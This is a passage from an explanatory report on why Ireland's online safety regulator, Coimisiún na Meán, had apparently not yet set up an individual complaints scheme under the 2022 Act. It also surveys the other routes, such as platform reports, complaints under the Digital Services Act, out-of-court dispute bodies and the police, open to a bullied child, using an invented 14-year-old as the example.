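If everything goes well, the regulator contacts the platform on Thursday, the platform removes the video, and the regulator closes the complaint because the content is gone. If the platform refuses, even a notice issued that same day could not bind it until at least 31 days after Aoife's first report, and the regulator would then have to give it time to comply. The regulator would also have to consider the uploader, who may be 14 as well. If copies appear on another platform, Aoife would have to start again by reporting them there.

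### Powers and duties

The Act uses "may" for things the regulator is free to do and "shall" for things it must do. It uses "may" for nearly everything Aoife would need.

| Subject | Wording | Time limit in the section |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code on how platforms handle complaints (139K) | may | none |
| Complaints scheme (139V) | may, once a suitable code applies | none |
| Dealing with a complaint under a scheme (139R) | may | none |
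| Plan for making schemes (139X) | shall | none for preparing it |
| Scheme for notifications by nominated bodies (139ZC) | shall | none |
| Figures on complaints received under a scheme (139Y) | shall | every year |
| Review of the complaints chapter (139Y) | shall | after five years |

The regulator can make a scheme for a type of content only if an online safety code already applies to the services concerned and covers how they handle complaints about that type. The expert group wanted stricter conditions. According to the Oireachtas record, Martin told the Dáil on 27 September that, in the group's view, the mechanism would not work fully until regulation of complaint handling had "become well established". The Act does not require this, or twelve months of monitoring. The regulator could legally make a scheme as soon as a suitable code applied and it had consulted on the draft, but it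 did not have to make one. These sections also do not provide the separate staff and funding for complaints that the group had insisted on.

The code requirement also keeps the General Scheme's gap for private messages. Under section 139L, a code can apply to private messaging services only for offence-specific content, so no scheme can cover complaints about ordinary bullying on a service such as WhatsApp.

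The plan is the only step towards a scheme that the Act firmly requires. It must describe how, and within what period, the regulator proposes to make schemes for every type of content that its complaint-handling codes cover, and it must give priority to content relating to or directed at children. The regulator must publish the plan "as soon as practicable" after preparing it, but the Act sets no deadline for preparing it, so it is hard to tell when the regulator is late. Section 139X also does not oblige the regulator to keep to the timetable it publishes.

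The Act gives charities a stronger guarantee than it gives individuals. Section 139ZC requires the regulator to make a scheme under which nominated bodies can notify it of concerns, including harmful content on a particular service, and to tell them of any action it takes as a result. This is the final version of the earlier super-complaint scheme. The Act also turns the committee's recommendation on quarterly reporting into a duty by requiring the regulator to make a code under which platforms must report at least every three months on how they handle users' complaints.

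The annual figures are to show how many complaints the regulator received under a scheme, how it resolved them and which categories they concerned, with case studies where it thinks them appropriate. There will be no complaints to count until a scheme exists. The five-year review does not depend on a scheme, because the five years run from the date the complaints chapter came into force. The Law Reform Commission dates both section 139R and section 139V from 15 March 2023, so the review is due in March 2028.

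## The delay since March 2023 and the routes open meanwhile

By early December 2026, almost four years after the President signed the Act, Coimisiún na Meán had apparently not made a complaints scheme, so a bullied person still could not use the mechanism. The regulator also does not appear to have consulted on a draft scheme or published the plan that section 139X requires. Coimisiún na Meán's *2026 Work Programme* (2026) lists its priorities for the year, from a community media fund to a new finance system, but includes neither a scheme nor the plan.

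The next step is up to the regulator, as the delay is not due to a missing ministerial order. S.I. No. 71 of 2023 commenced sections 139R and 139V, according to the Law Reform Commission. The Oireachtas record shows that Catherine Martin told parliament in October 2023 that she had commenced the Act that March.

### The expected start dates

In September 2022, RTÉ and *Complaints system for social media content to be set up by 2024* (The Journal, 2022) both reported the first estimate, that the mechanism would start by the end of 2024. Clare Daly, a child law solicitor, also expected a start by 2024, but added in *Independent complaints mechanism a welcome advance for online safety* that the time-frames and processes were still unclear.

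By February 2024, the regulator now planned to set up an individual complaints framework in 2025, beginning with younger victims of cyberbullying, according to the Irish Examiner's *'New age' of online regulation to tackle harmful content*. It was still following the expert group's plan, but was running a year late.

By 2025 the regulator was planning only to consider a mechanism, whereas a year earlier it had planned to establish one. Its work programme for 2025 promised a pilot to support children whom online content was putting in imminent danger. RTÉ's *Watchdog warns of rise in AI-generated child abuse images* described the pilot as "a precursor to consideration" of a wider mechanism, and the Law Society Gazette's *CnaM plans support initiative for children* (2025) likewise reported that it would feed into that consideration. Neither report gave a date.

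The 2026 programme continues the pilot but no longer connects it to a wider mechanism. The entry is a single line, so the omission may only reflect brevity. It is still a worse sign than the missed dates, because a late project normally stays in the programme.

The pilot is also an imperfect trial for a complaints scheme, because children at imminent risk are a small and urgent group. By helping them, the regulator could learn a good deal about working quickly with platforms, but much less about how many ordinary bullying complaints to expect or how to hear the uploader's side.

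### How much of the delay the Online Safety Code explains

The regulator could not make a scheme until it had a code on how platforms handle complaints. It adopted the first Online Safety Code, for video-sharing platforms, in October 2024, after consulting the public and its Youth Advisory Committee. The Code requires the platforms to run effective complaint-handling systems, according to Better Internet for Kids (2025), an EU programme that monitors national policy. In the Government of Ireland's *Statement from Taoiseach Simon Harris on Online Safety Code*, Harris, then Taoiseach (prime minister), said the Code marked "the end of an era of social media self-regulation".

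Coimisiún na Meán gave platforms nine months to prepare for the more detailed duties in Part B of the Online Safety Code, which took effect in July 2025. According to the Law Society Gazette, these duties included restricting cyberbullying content. By then, the regulator probably had the legal basis for a complaints scheme covering bullying on video-sharing platforms.

The expert group wanted at least 12 months of monitoring between the codes and the first scheme. Counting from the last of the Code's duties, which is the reading most favourable to the regulator, the time since March 2023 divides up like this:

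- 19 months to write and adopt the Code, up to October 2024
- 9 months for platforms to prepare, up to July 2025
- 12 months of monitoring, up to July 2026
- between 4 and 5 months since then

The group's sequence therefore accounts for about 40 of the nearly 45 months. Most of those 40 months went on getting a code written and into effect, which Martin had expected to take "a little while", and the rest was the monitoring year. If the complaint-handling duties applied before July 2025, the monitoring year would have ended earlier and more of the delay would be unexplained.

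This explains why nobody could complain in 2024, and why 2025 was too early if the regulator meant to follow the group's advice. It is a weaker explanation for the position at the end of 2026, because the regulator could have designed a scheme and consulted on it during the monitoring year, ready to open in the summer. The plan under section 139X did not have to wait for monitoring, because it has to cover the types of content in the complaint-handling codes, and the regulator has had such a code since October 2024. The expert group put its own work plan last, after a first scheme, and the regulator may be following that order, though the Act does not require it to.

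It is also unclear how closely the regulator has monitored complaint handling under the Code. It opened its first formal investigation under the Code, into the provider of X, on 8 September 2026. *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (Molloy, 2026) lists five questions for the investigators, none of them about how X handles users' complaints. One is whether X effectively stops children from seeing pornography and extreme violence, and the other four are about its parental controls. Supervisors can monitor a platform for a long time without opening a formal investigation, so this does not show that they ignored complaint handling. But there is little public evidence from which a parent could judge whether the condition for starting a scheme is any closer to being met.

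### The reasons for waiting

The official reason for the delay has always been that the codes must come first. After the regulator opened, Martin told parliament that she had stressed the importance of timely codes to its commissioners. Her officials held formal governance meetings with the regulator every quarter, and a February 2024 answer in the Oireachtas record lists the adoption of codes as one of the milestones in the regulator's workplan.

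There is good evidence that platforms' own reporting procedures needed improvement. Niamh Hodnett, the first Online Safety Commissioner, said in February 2024 that many people had "reporting fatigue" because they had reported content and got no result or had waited weeks. In September 2024 the regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, began a review of how platforms take reports of illegal content. On 2 December 2025 it opened investigations into TikTok and LinkedIn under the Digital Services Act's provisions on deceptive design and the reporting of illegal content.

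By the expert group's reasoning, these problems justify waiting longer, because a scheme that opened now would receive many complaints that platforms should have settled. The same problems are also why a child would need a scheme. If the regulator waits until every platform handles complaints well, the platforms that handle them worst will delay the remedy against themselves. A scheme limited to children and one kind of content, as the group proposed, would be a safer way to find out how bad the problem is.

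Staffing has become a weaker reason for the delay. Hodnett wrote in eolas Magazine's *Technology and innovation report* that the regulator had grown from 40 people to more than 260. By March 2026 it had almost 300, about the size Martin had envisaged for the longer term. But its workload has grown too. Its 2026 programme includes preparing for new functions under laws on accessibility, media freedom, political advertising and artificial intelligence.

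In early 2024 the ISPCC was receiving about four contacts a day about cyberbullying, which is some new evidence of demand. That is roughly 1,460 a year, more than twice the 650 or so complaints Ireland would receive at Australia's rate. Some of those contacts may come from the same child, and many callers want someone to talk to rather than a post removed. Even if every contact became a complaint, an office of this size could probably cope. The main uncertainty is still how many complaints would come from the rest of the EU.

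The Digital Services Act may be another reason for caution. It applies directly in every member state and aims at uniform rules, which limits how far a country can add its own requirements on the same matters. In its 2023 commentary *Ireland’s Content, Trust & Safety, AVS & Broadcasting Regulator Publishes Plan*, the law firm Bird & Bird noted that the regulator would enforce two laws on similar content with similar objectives. A platform that received an order under an Irish scheme might argue that EU law already determines how it must handle complaints.

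That risk seems manageable for a first scheme. The Online Safety Code gives effect to a different EU law, the audiovisual media directive, so a scheme for video-sharing platforms would have some EU legal basis of its own. The risk is probably greater for designated services outside that directive. The 2026 programme does not mention a legal conflict as a reason for delay, and the regulator could explain any such concern in the section 139X plan.

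### Pressure since 2023 and a new commissioner

The campaigners of 2021 had asked for one specific thing, but much of the later debate about online safety has been on other subjects. In a Dáil debate in December 2025, Patrick O'Donovan, by then the minister responsible, called online safety a top priority (Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Online safety* (2025)). In February 2026, Hodnett told the Oireachtas Media Committee about the dangers of AI for children, and an official would not rule out making company directors personally liable for breaches, according to RTÉ's *Department not ruling out holding social media bosses liable*.

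Children's advocates continue to raise the issue. Fiona Jennings of the ISPCC said in 2024 that cyberbullying was "very much alive". The Irish Examiner's *Social media firms have 'too much discretion' over children's online safety* reports that the Ombudsman for Children's Office, in evidence for the Oireachtas Children's Committee, asked for "child-friendly complaints mechanisms", safer design and age checks that respect privacy. Platforms could provide such complaints mechanisms by improving their own procedures, so the request puts less pressure on the regulator than a demand for a scheme under section 139V would.

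Hodnett wrote in eolas Magazine that the Online Safety Framework had been "fully in place" since July 2025. Her description covers the Digital Services Act, the EU regulation on terrorist content and the Irish Act behind the Code. On that view, the framework is complete without a complaints scheme, which helps explain why the scheme could no longer appear on the annual list.

Her successor is Sinéad McSweeney. Heslin (2026) announced the appointment for the regulator on 17 November in *Statement on the appointment of Sinéad McSweeney as Online Safety Commissioner*. McSweeney spent a decade at Twitter and eight years in senior roles with the Garda Síochána and the Police Service of Northern Ireland. The statement does not mention individual complaints, but it puts her in charge of the policy, research and strategy division, which would presumably design a scheme. Twitter's lobbying in 2021,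 when it was wary of takedown rules, is a poor guide to what she will do. Her police experience could be useful, because any scheme that covers criminal content will depend on quick answers from the Garda Síochána.

### What a bullied person can do now

The several routes available without the scheme differ mainly in whether anyone can make the platform remove the content and whether they help with bullying that breaks no law.

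| Route | Who decides | Can removal follow? | Is lawful bullying covered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report to the platform, then appeal within it | The platform | Yes, immediately if it agrees | Yes, if the platform's rules forbid it |
| Regulator's contact centre | Nobody; staff give advice | Only indirectly | For advice |
| Complaint under the Digital Services Act | The regulator, a counterpart abroad or the European Commission | Only indirectly | Only if the platform has broken that Act |
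| Out-of-court dispute body | The certified body | Yes, if the platform accepts the decision | Probably, if the platform's rules forbid it |
| Garda Síochána | Police and prosecutors, then a court | Sometimes | No |

Aoife, the invented 14-year-old whose classmates mocked her in a video, would have to report it to the platform first in any case. If the platform is a video-sharing platform under the Code, it should have rules against cyberbullying. If it rejects her report, she can appeal internally. Going through the platform is the fastest route in the table and probably accounts for most successful removals.

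If that fails, Aoife or her mother can ring the regulator's contact centre, which was due to open on 19 February 2024, two days after the Digital Services Act began to apply to all platforms. It takes calls on weekdays from 8am to 6pm. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Digital Regulator*, people can report trouble contacting or complaining to a platform, as well as removed content and suspended accounts. Being able to report a suspended account would have been useful to Alicia O'Sullivan, whose deleted account the individual complaints mechanism would not cover. The staff can explain Aoife's options, but they cannot rule that the video should come down. If she were at imminent risk of harm, the pilot might be able to support her.

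A user can also make a formal complaint to the regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, under the Digital Services Act. According to its *Digital Services Act complaints process*, the regulator first checks that the complaint meets three conditions: the user must be in Ireland, or elsewhere in the EU if another member state has passed the complaint on; the provider must be established in Ireland; and the complaint must concern a possible breach of the Act. It then assesses who has jurisdiction. Aoife could complain that the platform ignored her report or gave her no means of appeal, but not simply that the video is cruel.

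These complaints can lead to serious action, but slowly. Four groups, including the digital rights network EDRi, complained about how Meta steers users towards feeds based on profiling. The regulator announced an investigation about a year later, on 5 May 2026, according to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026). Such action could help millions of people, but it is too slow for a teenager who needs a video removed within a week.

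Out-of-court dispute bodies come closest to what the campaigners wanted, because they review individual decisions by platforms. The regulator certified the first one based in Ireland, Appeals Centre Europe, in October 2024, and announced a second, Impress Dispute Resolutions, in June 2026. These bodies can consider complaints that a platform's internal system has not resolved, and the Digital Services Act normally gives them up to 90 days to decide. Their main weakness is that their decisions are not binding (Coimisiún na Meán, *Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified*, 2026), so a platform that loses can still leave the content up.

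If the content may be criminal, such as intimate images or harassment, Aoife can go to the Garda Síochána. If someone's life or safety is threatened, the regulator advises ringing the emergency number, 112. The post may stay up while the police investigate the person responsible. Suing is harder if the bully is anonymous. Daly pointed out in 2022 that social media companies cannot reveal a poster's identity without a court order, and that applying to the High Court is expensive and slow.

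A charity also cannot take Aoife's case to Coimisiún na Meán through the regulator's pilot programme for civil society groups. In its *Civil Society Organisations Guidance* (2026), the regulator asks these groups for well-sourced evidence of systemic problems and rules out individual complaints and single items of content. The ISPCC could use the programme to report that a platform routinely ignores children, with Aoife as one example among many.

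That leaves the content limitation notice, which the regulator can issue without a complaints scheme. It is the only one of these powers that could require a platform to act on lawful bullying. In March 2026, three years after the complaints sections came into force, the regulator was still planning to "develop and operationalise a policy" on using it. Coimisiún na Meán's *Strategy Statement 2025* (2025) states that the regulator has no "powers to compel the immediate take-down of online content". This is accurate, since a platform has at least 28 days to respond before a notice binds it, but a parent could easily read it to mean that the regulator cannot order a removal at all.
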